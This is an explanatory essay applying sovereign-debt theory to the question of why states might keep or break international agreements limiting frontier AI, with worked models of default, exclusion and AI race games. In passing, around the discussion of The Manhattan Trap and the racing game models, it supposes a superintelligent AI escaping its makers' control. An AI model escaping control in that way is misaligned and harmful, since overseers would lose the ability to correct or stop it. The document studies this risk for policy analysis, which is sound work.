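# Lessons from sovereign debt for making international AI agreements credible

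## Why a state may later want to break an AI agreement it chose to sign

Sovereign debt is money a national government owes, often to lenders abroad. No bankruptcy court can take over a country and sell it off to repay creditors, yet governments have borrowed across borders for centuries and have mostly repaid. An AI restriction agreement is an agreement between states to limit how they develop or use the most capable AI systems, for example by capping the computing power used in training. No court could force a state to keep such an agreement either. Economists' explanations for why governments repay include the fear of losing future credit, sanctions, pledged assets and trouble at home, and each of these might also help an AI agreement hold.

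### A loan that no court can enforce

Suppose a government wants to build a port that costs 100 and will bring in 130. Foreign lenders will put up the 100 if they get 110 back, so a government that can bind itself to repay comes out 20 ahead. But once the port is built, the government can either repay and keep 20, or refuse and keep all 130. Lenders who foresee this will not lend, so the port never gets built, and the government misses out on the 20 because it could not bind itself to repay. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out.

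Private borrowers can credibly promise to repay because a court can seize their property if they don't. Governments mostly cannot, because of sovereign immunity, the doctrine that one state's courts do not judge another state. The doctrine has weakened since the 1970s, as American and British statutes have let creditors sue foreign governments over commercial dealings, including bonds. But creditors still struggle to collect, because most of what a government owns is inside its own borders and the law protects its embassies and military property abroad.

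A government can default on its debt or repudiate it. Default is any full or partial failure to pay on the agreed terms, including a missed interest payment or a forced swap into bonds worth less. Repudiation is an outright denial that the government owes the debt, as when the Soviet government disowned the Tsar's loans in 1918. A government that defaults normally goes on to negotiate with its lenders, while one that repudiates its debt sees nothing to negotiate about.

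Mateos-Planas, McCrary and colleagues (2025), in *Commitment in the canonical sovereign default model*, estimate how much a government loses because it cannot bind itself to repay. In the standard model, a government with an uncertain income borrows from lenders who charge for the risk of default. Each year it repays or defaults, whichever looks better. Defaulting reduces its output and shuts it out of the credit market for a while. With one-year debt, the government defaults 3% of the time, pays a spread (the extra interest over a safe borrower) of about 5 percentage points, and can carry debt of only about 4% of a year's output.

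The economists then changed one thing, letting the government commit a year ahead to the circumstances in which it would default. In exchange for cheaper loans, it now repays even in years when it would rather not. The government never defaulted in a simulation of 15 million periods, and the spread fell to zero. There were still no defaults after the economists removed nearly every penalty for defaulting. Debt rose to about 47 times yearly output, with some 80% of output going to interest. These figures should not be read as a forecast, because the model's government is very impatient and its lenders will lend anything they are sure of getting back. The government defaulted only when the economists added a rare disaster that cut income by about a third, and even then only once in millions of periods.

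The results for long-term debt matter more for treaties. When the debt ran for five years and the promise covered only the next quarter, commitment barely helped. The average spread rose from 8.2 to 8.8 points because the government used its slightly better terms to borrow more. Lenders still had to worry about every later quarter and about dilution, where a government takes on new debt that lowers the value of the old debt without missing a payment. Default disappeared once the government also committed itself against dilution. A promise that covered a full year cut default to less than 1% of the time.

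An AI agreement would resemble long-term debt, because a promise to stay under a cap for a few months is of little use to a partner who has to plan for a decade. The agreement could also be diluted, as such debt can. A state could stay under the cap while stockpiling chips and improving its algorithms, until it could prepare a breach in a few weeks instead of two years.

### What an AI agreement would ask of states

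A typical proposal would have each party keep its training runs below a threshold of computing power, declare its large data centers and accept some form of inspection. The parts of such an agreement correspond fairly well to those of a loan.

| | Foreign loan | AI restriction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The borrowing government | Every party |
| Who relies on the promise | The lenders | Every other party |
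| What the promising state gets | Money, at the start | The others' restraint, for as long as it lasts |
| What counts as payment | Interest and principal on set dates | Staying within the limits, every day |
| What counts as default | A late, reduced or missing payment | Exceeding a limit or obstructing inspectors |
| What counts as repudiation | Denying that the debt exists | Denying that the agreement binds |
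| When the obligation ends | With the last payment | When the agreement does |

AI agreements differ from sovereign debt in two main ways. First, every party is both debtor and creditor, because each owes restraint to the others and is owed it in return. Second, a cheated party can immediately stop restraining itself, whereas a lender cannot take back money that a government has already spent. The cheated party therefore has a ready punishment, but using it ends the mutual restraint it signed up for.

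The other difference is that each party to an AI agreement owes continued restraint, so its obligation is never fully discharged. A borrower's temptation to default shrinks as it repays the loan, but a signatory's temptation to break the agreement may well grow, because better chips and algorithms raise the value of the system it is forgoing under an unchanged cap. A lender also loses at most what it was owed if the borrower defaults, whereas a state that kept its word on AI could lose its security if another state did not.

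In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these steps limits how capable either country's systems may become.

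### When keeping the promise pays

The forces on each side fit into one line. It is a summary device for comparing loans with AI agreements and comes from no published model:

G ≤ p × (V + S + K + H)

A state keeps its promise when this condition holds. G is what the state gains from a breach before the others respond. For the port builder, G is the 110 it does not pay back. For a party to an AI agreement, G is the lead it can build during the detection lag, which is the time between a breach and the others' response, so a longer lag makes G larger.

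On the right, p is the probability that the others detect the breach and attribute it to the right state. The terms in the bracket are the state's losses if the breach is detected. V is the future cooperation it loses. S is sanctions, meaning penalties that others deliberately impose beyond refusing new deals of the same kind. K is any assets the state pledged in advance and forfeits, and H is the harm at home to its banks and firms or to the government's standing.

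Let G be 40, and let V, S, K and H be 50, 20, 10 and 10:

- If p = 0.5, the expected cost is 0.5 × 90 = 45, and keeping the promise pays.
- If p = 0.4, the expected cost is 0.4 × 90 = 36, and the breach pays.

Because p, the probability that a breach is noticed, multiplies the whole bracket, even severe penalties do not deter a breach that nobody would notice. Writers on sovereign debt rarely dwell on this, since a missed bond payment is public almost at once and p is close to 1. For AI agreements, the value of p is still an open question.

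The condition is crude because it treats a government as one calculating person, puts money, security and reputation on a single scale, and assumes the bracket is fixed, although a large enough shift in power could empty it. It still shows that two states can sign the same text and face very different temptations to break it.

### Whether there is any temptation

For a loan, G is positive by arithmetic. For AI, people disagree about its sign.

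In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the law and security site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China individually. Their companion piece, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), added that outsiders can verify and audit limits on that development. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". If a state that breaks the agreement runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds, it may gain little by cheating, or even end up worse off.

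Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dangers of racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, grow with the advantage it would bring. They accept the racers' premise that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would have reason to attack the project before it finished. An AI able to overpower a superpower's army would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped control. The few people in charge of it could also overturn their own government as easily as a foreign one.

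Others argue that a lead is worth the risk. In a 2024 passage quoted by a LessWrong writer known as Ikaxas in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that months of delay could leave a country behind for good and that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy. Hunter Ash, whom Ikaxas also quotes, argued that a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and that the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. With superintelligence, according to Ash, building and firing are the same act, so the side that kept its word has nothing left to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

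Others reach the same conclusion by considering ordinary military competition. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) started from AI's potential to increase a state's power. AsiaOne reported that Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions and said in the same interview that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

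### Which beliefs produce which game

Ikaxas checked Ash's 50% figure with a small model in which two states each choose to pause or to build. If both pause, nothing changes and each scores zero. A state that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains W, and the other state loses W. The winner loses control with probability q, in which case both states suffer a disaster of size D. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

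A state that builds while the other pauses can then expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is G, the gain from cheating a partner who complies, and it reaches zero when q equals W/(W + D). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that this tipping point is 50% only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

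Below the tipping point, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. Above it, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter wants to keep hunting the stag only if the others do. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), thought the stag hunt described global AI competition better than the prisoner's dilemma. Changing Ikaxas's assumptions produces two other games.

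| What a state believes | The game | What an agreement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster is very low, and winning is better than losing is bad | Deadlock: both prefer racing to pausing | Nothing will help, since neither side wants it |
| Risk is below the tipping point | Prisoner's dilemma: G is positive | Penalties that outweigh G |
| Risk is above the tipping point | Stag hunt: G is negative while the others comply | Assurance that the others comply |
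| Risk is high, and even the losing side's AI could cause the disaster | Harmony: pausing is best whatever the others do | Very little |

Ikaxas concluded that a treaty in a stag hunt needs no enforcement, strictly speaking, and that the hard part is assurance. That is right, but assurance can be very hard to get. On Ikaxas's payoffs, a state does better by pausing only if it thinks the chance that the other side is also pausing is above (1 − q)W/(qD), where q is the risk of disaster, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the state needs to be certain of its partner at a 10% risk, 81% sure at 12%, and 44% sure at 20%. An agreement is therefore hopeless below a 10% risk, and a sensible government might still refuse to rely on one at 10%.

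Ash's fear of losing matters here because the worse it is to lose, the more confidence a state needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence it needs rises from 44% to 62%. As Ikaxas noted, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect where the tipping point lies. Wagman (2026) made the general point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

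Katzke and Futerman were more optimistic. They argued that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their example, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a mutual race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but then racing would never be the better choice, which contradicts their own definition of the game.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice as long as the other state has more than a one in nine chance of complying. But this result depends on valuing a lone lead in superintelligence at only a fifth of mutual restraint, which Aschenbrenner would dispute.

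Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a state could choose to race despite knowing the risks. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers a Chinese victory no better than a loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence, because that is the smaller risk. To change that choice, an agreement would have to bring the American estimate of the chance that China will cheat below 10%.

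Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have mostly started from the more pessimistic game, the prisoner's dilemma, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon do in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the United States and China in a single round and found that they end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Root then added sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each made matters worse. The result for repeated rounds is discouraging because repetition is usually expected to help rivals cooperate. Adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time, however, could open a way out. Root and Ikaxas start from opposite assumptions, but in both analyses the outlook depends heavily on how much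 danger the players see.

### Why the temptation can arrive late

A commitment works by making a breach less attractive, and Katzke and Futerman thought that no realistic commitment between states could do this enough when survival is at stake. That conclusion threatens any attempt to apply lessons from sovereign debt to AI agreements. It is probably right for an all-out dash to superintelligence, which freezing a state's assets would not prevent. But most breaches of a cap on training runs would be smaller. A run somewhat over the limit might gain a state a few months' lead and add little to the danger. If risk rises faster than advantage as systems grow more capable, a modest overshoot can benefit a state even where an all-out race would not. Lost cooperation, sanctions and forfeited assets could plausibly deter breaches of that size.

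Writers also disagree about how the closeness of the race affects an agreement. Aschenbrenner thought a tight race would make any agreement unstable. An article in Lawfare argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers would then get transformative AI at about the same time, preserving the balance between them. Both claims can be true, because rivals who are level each have a lot to gain from a truce but could also pull ahead with a little cheating. The port builder was in the same position, and wanted to sign and, soon afterward, to default. When the gap is wide, it is harder to get the weaker side to sign at all. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

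A government's beliefs can also change after it signs. Suppose again that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that a government signs when it puts the risk of losing control at 20%. Its G is then −1.0 W, and it doesn't want to cheat a partner that complies. Five years later, its scientists have learned a lot about controlling AI, and its estimate of the risk falls to 5%, which raises G to +0.5 W. The agreement's text and the partner's conduct haven't changed, but the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Better control of AI is one of the main things the signatories would hope to gain from a pause, so an agreement that rests only on fear of losing control gets weaker as it succeeds. The consequences that deter a breach have to be in place before then, while every party still wants to be bound.

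## How the loss of future cooperation can deter a breach

Lenders' threat never to lend again works only on a borrower that expects to need another loan. The government that built the port already has its port and may never need one. *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) models a borrower that expects to borrow again, and *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) explains the model in plain words.

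### A country with good years and bad years

The country in the model has an income that varies from year to year, as a farming country's might. Its people want to consume about the same amount every year, so the government borrows after a poor harvest and repays after a good one. If it refuses to repay, it faces exclusion, meaning that others refuse to deal again with a party that broke its promise. In the model, exclusion is permanent, although real defaulters have often been able to borrow again.

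Payment falls due in a good year, and the government must then decide whether to pay. If it keeps the money, its people consume more that year, but they will have no loan to rely on in any later bad year.

Suppose a country's income alternates between 12 in good years and 8 in bad ones. The country borrows 2 in each bad year and repays 2.1 in each good one, so it consumes 10 in bad years and 9.9 in good ones. After a default, it can neither borrow nor save, so it consumes exactly its income each year. Let the benefit from consumption be the natural logarithm of the amount consumed, a standard choice that makes each extra unit worth less than the one before.

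- Defaulting lets the country consume 12 this year instead of 9.9, a gain of ln(12/9.9) ≈ 0.192.
- Next year it consumes 8 instead of 10, a loss of ln(10/8) ≈ 0.223.

The loss is bigger than the gain but comes a year later, so the choice depends on the discount factor, which is the weight the government puts on next year relative to this year. The same gain and loss recur in every later pair of years, so comparing them for one pair is enough. The government does better by repaying if its discount factor is at least 0.192/0.223, or about 0.86. For example, a government with a discount factor of 0.95 repays, and one with 0.8 defaults.

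Larger loans are harder to support. At a discount factor of 0.95 and the same 5% interest, the government would repay a loan of up to about 2.9 and default on anything larger, so well-informed lenders would lend no more than that. Eaton and Gersovitz called this limit a credit ceiling and pointed out that banks such as Morgan Guaranty set a limit for each country. They also argued that, when income is predictable, the ceiling is higher for countries whose income swings more, because exclusion from borrowing hurts them more, even though countries with steady incomes look like safer borrowers. If income alternates between 11 and 9 and the loan is half as large, the government gains from repaying only if its discount factor is at least slightly above 0.95.

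Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986) concluded in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk* that where lenders understand the borrower's situation, weak penalties lead to little lending rather than to many defaults. If the same holds for AI, weak penalties will mostly produce loose agreements or none at all, so an absence of breaches would not show that the penalties are strong. Penalties too weak to support a strict cap on training runs might still support a looser one.

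Aguiar and Amador (2013) explain in *Sovereign Debt*, a review of the theory, that a country is most tempted to default in good years. Those are the years when it has to pay and least needs a loan. The equivalent for AI is a year in which a state finds a much better training method and could do more than ever with the computing power it has promised not to use.

Real defaults are nevertheless more common in bad years. Aguiar and Amador cite data on 169 defaults in which output averaged 1.6 percentage points below trend when the default began, although in more than a third of them it was at or above trend. Eaton and Gersovitz reasoned that a run of bad years can leave a government owing money when it is least able to repay. A state falling steadily behind in AI might break an agreement out of similar desperation.

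### When the relationship may end

The good and bad years in this example go on forever. If instead there were a chance each year that the relationship between the country and its lenders would end for a reason unrelated to the country's conduct, future loans would be a weaker reason to repay, since they might never come. With a discount factor of 0.95, the government repays only if 0.95 × (1 − the yearly chance of an ending) is at least 0.86, so it would not repay if that chance were above about 9%. Lenders would also charge for the risk of losing their money. If they raised the interest rate enough to cover that risk, the government would not repay if the chance were above about 4.5%.

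A known end date is worse still, as Eaton and colleagues showed by reasoning backward. A government won't repay in the final year, because it has no later loans to lose. Lenders foresee this and make no loan that falls due then. The government then has nothing to lose by defaulting the year before, and the argument repeats until no loan is possible at any date. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agreement with a fixed expiry date.

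According to Eaton and colleagues, exclusion also fails once a borrower has only payments left to make and no more money to receive. The port builder is in that position as soon as the port is finished. Eaton and Gersovitz warned that fast-growing countries may have little reason to repay, because they don't expect to need the market again.

A state that expects a decisive lead in AI resembles a fast-growing country. Such a lead would be a power shift, a change in relative strength large enough that the stronger side no longer needs the other's cooperation or fears its punishment. The limit in the loan example was a 9% yearly chance, which amounts to even odds within about seven years. A government that thought a power shift more likely than not within that time would be past the limit.

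V, the future cooperation lost after a detected breach, shrinks as the relationship becomes more likely to end. Suppose cooperation is worth the same amount every year and the discount factor is 0.95. If the relationship is sure to last, a breach puts about 19 years' worth of cooperation at stake. If it has a 5% chance of ending each year, that falls to about 9 years' worth. A 10% chance reduces it to about 6, and a 30% chance to about 2. In the earlier example, with G at 40, V at 50 and a 50% chance of detection, keeping the promise was the better choice. Halving V reduces the expected loss from a breach from 45 to 32.5, which is less than G, so breaching becomes the better choice.

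Leaders may have shorter horizons than their countries. A second-term American president who cares mainly about results before leaving office gives little weight to cooperation that would benefit a successor. Eaton and colleagues described a similar problem among lenders, since a person with few years left has little reason to bear the cost of punishing a defaulter. A bank can outlast its owners, but they still want it to punish defaulters because the value of their shares depends on its reputation. An AI agreement would need comparable institutions on each side, such as ministries, armed forces or a ruling party, that expect to be around when the consequences arrive.

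Detecting a breach quickly can make up for a low value of future cooperation (V), because it reduces what a state gains by cheating (G). It does not help if a brief lead is all the state needs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips that could enforce rules themselves, considers the possibility that a brief but large breach could bring a decisive advantage before others respond. If verification worked in nearly real time, the state might have to complete the breach within hours.

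### Whether others will see a breach and respond

So the threat of exclusion can deter a breach only if the government puts enough weight on future benefits and cooperation has no known end date. Everyone must also see the breach, and others must actually refuse to deal with the government afterward.

Even in lending, some of what matters is hidden. Eaton and colleagues discuss a model by Kenneth Kletzer in which lenders cannot see how much a country has borrowed elsewhere. The country ends up with more debt, at a higher interest rate, and is worse off than if lenders could see its other borrowing. Similarly, a state that intends to keep an AI agreement would have its own reason to welcome inspection, because partners can safely offer it more if they can check its conduct.

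A breach is also hard to recognize if nobody has said what would count as one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how their November understanding would work in practice.

Even when others see a breach, whether they punish it depends on what they would lose by doing so. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, lenders compete until they earn no profit on a loan, so they lose nothing by refusing to lend. A lender who is already owed money has more to lose. Eaton and colleagues describe a model by Martin Hellwig in which cutting off a struggling borrower guarantees a default, while lending a little more keeps some chance of repayment. The borrower counts on the extra money and spends faster, and a lender who foresees this never lends in the first place.

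A state that catches its partner in a small breach of an AI agreement is in much the same position as Hellwig's lender. Ending the agreement would restart the race, so the state may prefer to overlook the breach. A partner that expects this can cheat a little at a time.

Outsiders can also weaken exclusion. Eaton and Gersovitz recount that the United States struggled to enforce a credit embargo against Chile in 1970–72, after Chile announced that it was rescheduling its debts without its lenders' agreement. Yet when Chile's economy worsened, even the Soviet Union reportedly gave no financial help until the World Bank had reopened its lending. If one of two AI superpowers breaches an agreement, the other can impose the main punishment alone by ending its own restraint. Withholding chips would require a coalition, because several countries supply the equipment for making advanced chips.

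### Why a sufficient threat may still fail

Even when all these conditions hold, cooperation is only one of several possible equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of plans that no party wants to change, given what the others plan to do. *Robust predictions in dynamic policy games* (Passadore and Xandri, 2024) finds two extreme equilibria in a model like Eaton and Gersovitz's. In the best, the government borrows to smooth its consumption and never faces a panic. In the worst, lenders will pay nothing for its bonds because they expect it to default. With no future credit to protect, the government has no reason to repay, which makes the lenders' expectation correct.

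Lenders' beliefs also affect how much debt a country can carry. In *Sovereign debt dynamics at the brink of default*, Zwart (2026) found that lenders who routinely allow for default demand higher yields, which sharply reduces the debt a government can sustain. Distrust can outlast its cause. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank launched a debt relief program for poor countries in 1996, but when debts built up again, the first countries to default did so at levels similar to or below their previous peaks. Zwart concluded that relief had not permanently changed lenders' minds.

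A stag hunt between two AI powers has a similar bad equilibrium, in which both race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a narrative that such a race is inevitable, and says that so far only Washington appears to be spreading it. If other governments come to believe it, they will have good reason to race too. At the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

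A state can improve others' expectations by complying when doing so requires a sacrifice. Passadore and Xandri showed that a government's choice to repay limits how pessimistic it can be. Suppose repaying leads either to a good outcome worth 10 or to a bad one worth 0, while defaulting brings a sure 6. A government that repays must think the bad outcome has at most a 40% chance, or it would have taken the 6. Likewise, a state that gives up a lot to stay under an AI cap must expect the agreement to last, and this can encourage its partners if they can confirm that it complied.

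Experiments give some idea of how people behave when they can choose between cooperation and conflict. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas. In the repeated games, there was a fixed probability of another round after each one. For one set of payoffs, the economists estimated how many players cooperate in the first round after playing a given number of games.

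| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the prospect of a long relationship, but beginners hardly do. States negotiating a first AI agreement would be beginners, and they might not get a second game. Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that cooperation being an equilibrium is not enough to make most people cooperate. Cooperation was common only when it was a good bet even for someone unsure what the other player would do.

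Players in the experiment in *Facing the Grim Truth* had much less reason for such doubts because their opponents were robots. They cooperated in the opening round 9.5% of the time when the chance of another round was 10%, and 76% of the time when it was 70%. That rise was much steeper than in games between people. A state might get some of the same benefit by making its responses to compliance and to a breach as predictable as it can.

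### What AI powers would lose

Between AI powers, the value of future cooperation (V) would come mainly from the other side's restraint, shared safety knowledge and trade in chips. Each counts toward V only to the extent that a state would get more of it by complying than by cheating.

Of the benefits a state could lose by breaching an agreement, the other side's restraint is probably the most valuable. The threat to withdraw it is believable, because a state whose partner has started racing will usually want to race too. But the value of that restraint depends on who is ahead. In Ikaxas's model, with a 5% risk of losing control and a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, two evenly matched states that go from mutual restraint to a race each lose 0.45 W, where W is the value of winning. A state that thinks it has a 75% chance of winning loses nothing. The threat is therefore weakest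 against the leader, which may also be the state best placed to gain from a breach.

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September are small steps toward sharing safety knowledge. Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

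Exchanges of safety techniques could be very valuable but still do little to deter a breach. Nobody can take back a technique that a partner has already learned, so a country that cheated would lose only future help. Withholding that help could also backfire, since an accident in one country might harm the other.

Chips are easier to withhold, but only if the seller would otherwise be selling them. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) lists American chip curbs among the disputes still open when Trump went to Shenzhen. China would lose nothing by forfeiting access to a chip it could not buy anyway. An agreement that opened the chip trade would add to V, whereas an embargo on unrelated goods would count as a sanction.

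Selling chips also raises G, because the buyer could use them in a breach. A model of foreign investment that Eaton and colleagues describe suggests why the trade might still help deter one. A government can seize foreign-owned machinery, but it wears out, and foreign investors can refuse to replace it. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer that wanted to keep up would need to buy the next generation too.

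The timing of deliveries matters too. Aguiar and Amador explain that a benefit promised for later strengthens the incentive to comply in every year before it arrives. Better chips promised for year five would give a state a reason to comply until then, while chips delivered in year one would give it no reason afterward. But late rewards do little to deter a government that expects a power shift before year five or doubts the trade will last. Wu reported that Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by just two months at their September summit. A buyer that can soon make comparable chips would lose even less by breaching.

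## Why that deterrent fails when the defaulter can provide for itself

In the loan example, exclusion hurt because a country that had defaulted could neither borrow nor save. Real governments can save by holding foreign bank deposits, other governments' bonds and gold, even when nobody will lend to them. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) proved in *Is to Forgive to Forget?* that, under fairly general conditions, being able to save this way is enough to remove the fear of losing future credit as a reason to repay.

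### Saving instead of borrowing

The same country has an income of 12 in good years and 8 in bad ones. It borrowed 2 last year and now owes 2.1. If it refuses to pay, it can put 2 in a foreign bank at 5% interest and consume the other 10. In the next bad year it withdraws 2.1 and consumes 10.1. In the next good year it saves 2 again, and so on.

| What the country does | Consumption in good years | Consumption in bad years |
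|---|---|---|
| Borrows and repays | 9.9 | 10 |
| Defaults, and cannot save | 12 | 8 |
| Defaults, and saves | 10 | 10.1 |

A government that defaults and saves is better off by 0.1 every year than one that repays, so even the most patient government defaults. When saving was impossible, a government with a discount factor above about 0.86 repaid. The extra 0.1 is the income from the 2.1 of debt the defaulter did not pay, since at 5% interest, 0.1 a year starting today is worth exactly 2.1.

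Even without the interest, the country could keep gold in its own vault and consume 10 every year, which is better than 9.9 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would be better off even if the vault lost about 5% of its contents each year.

Saving is easy here because good and bad years alternate. If harvests were unpredictable, a run of bad ones could empty the account. Bulow and Rogoff therefore considered a better instrument, the cash-in-advance contract, which is an insurance policy that the country pays for in full up front. If good and bad harvests are equally likely, the country might pay 2 this year to receive 4.2 next year after a bad harvest and nothing after a good one. The average payout is 2.1, which gives the country a normal 5% return on its payment. The insurer can safely sell the policy even to a notorious defaulter because the country has already paid.

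### The proof in words

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the country is too small to affect the world interest rate, and many investors compete for its business. Everyone can see its income and its payments. Investors can make binding promises because courts in their own countries enforce them. No creditor can interfere with the country's trade or seize its savings abroad, so the worst that can happen to a defaulter is that nobody lends to it again. The proof assumes nothing about the country's preferences except that it prefers more to less.

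The country's wealth is what investors would pay for a claim to all its present and future income. Its debt is the value of what lenders can expect to receive from it, minus what they will pay out. Debt can't exceed wealth, so there is a highest share of wealth that debt ever reaches, which we call k. In the example, debt peaks at 2.1 in good years, when wealth is about 211, so k is about 1%.

1. The country waits until its debt is at that peak. Then it stops paying its lenders and spends the money on a cash-in-advance contract instead.
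2. The contract pays out, next year, the difference between k times the country's wealth and the debt it would have had. Debt never exceeds k times wealth, so the difference is never negative and the insurer never has to ask for more money.
3. The country buys a similar contract every year. Each time, it contributes what it would have paid its lenders, less a share k of that year's income.

The country now has the same protection against bad years as before and also keeps an extra 1% or so of its income. In the example, it consumes about 10.02 in good years and 10.08 in bad ones, which splits the gain from defaulting between good and bad years slightly differently than the bank account did.

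A government that can do this will not pay when its debt is at its peak. The argument works for any k above zero, so lenders can't solve the problem by setting a lower ceiling, and reputation cannot support any debt.

A second theorem shows that lenders who can hurt a defaulter directly can lend up to the value of that harm, and that a good repayment record doesn't raise the limit. In the compliance condition, V is then zero for a borrower, which leaves only sanctions, forfeited assets and harm at home. With the earlier figures, these total 40, which is no more than the gain from a breach even if detection is certain.

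Governments still borrow. Bulow and Rogoff thought this was because creditors have legal rights in their own countries, and in other work they modeled repayment as a bargain struck under the threat that creditors would use those rights. A defaulter can't simply switch to saving abroad if its old creditors can seize the savings. Other economists have tried to show that reputation can still deter default.

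### Partners who cheat a cheater

To save abroad, a country has to hand over money and trust a foreigner to give it back. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, objected that Bulow and Rogoff assumed that insurers can commit to future payments but the borrower cannot. In Kletzer and Wright's own model, neither side can commit, so every payment is voluntary. A borrower with an uncertain income deals with lenders whose income is steady, and nobody can store goods from one year to the next.

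Suppose the borrower stops paying its first lender and turns to a second. When the second lender's loan falls due, the first lender can offer to take the borrower back for less than the borrower owes the second. The borrower accepts, and the second lender loses its money. If the borrower instead pays a new partner in advance, the partner keeps the payment. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody deals with a defaulter until it has settled with its first lender. Kletzer and Wright called this strategy "cheat the cheater" and cited evidence that Maghribi traders used it in the late Middle Ages.

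The punishment in Kletzer and Wright's model also avoids a weakness of permanent exclusion, which deprives the lender of a customer and so gives both sides a reason to end it. The lender withholds money only until the borrower makes a payment large enough to give the lender the whole gain from resuming the relationship. This can take as little as one period. The borrower is as badly off as under permanent exclusion, but the lender profits from enforcing the punishment.

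A similar rule might help with small breaches of an AI agreement, which a partner might otherwise overlook for fear of restarting the race. It could require a state that cheated to idle some of its data centers for several months while its partner kept training, so that the partner would gain something by responding.

However, this argument that reputation can still deter default assumes that nobody can store anything. A vault of gold doesn't depend on anyone else's promise, and in the example it was enough to make default profitable. Stored gold is a poorer substitute for borrowing when harvests are unpredictable, so some lending might survive. A state that breaks an AI agreement is more like the owner of the vault, because the chips, models and expertise it builds up are at home, where no partner can withhold them.

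Aguiar and Amador describe two other replies. In a model by Mark Wright, a few foreign banks could honor cash-in-advance contracts but choose not to offer them, because offering them would disrupt established lending relationships. For a similar reason, the few companies that make the most advanced chips might turn away a state that broke an AI agreement. In a model by Amador, rival political groups compete for public money, so a defaulting country cannot rely on its savings lasting until it needs them. That reply doesn't carry over well to AI, because one government can use a powerful model without using it up for the next.

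### Trust that carries over to other fields

Bulow and Rogoff's theorem is about a partial reputation, which counts in only one field. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe studied general reputation, where a government that breaks its word to lenders also loses trust elsewhere. According to Aguiar and Amador, this loss of trust can reduce trade, output or investment without any action by creditors' courts. Kletzer and Wright explain that Cole and Kehoe's lenders think some governments may value honesty for its own sake. A default shows that the government is not one of them, which also matters to a foreign company deciding whether to build a factory there.

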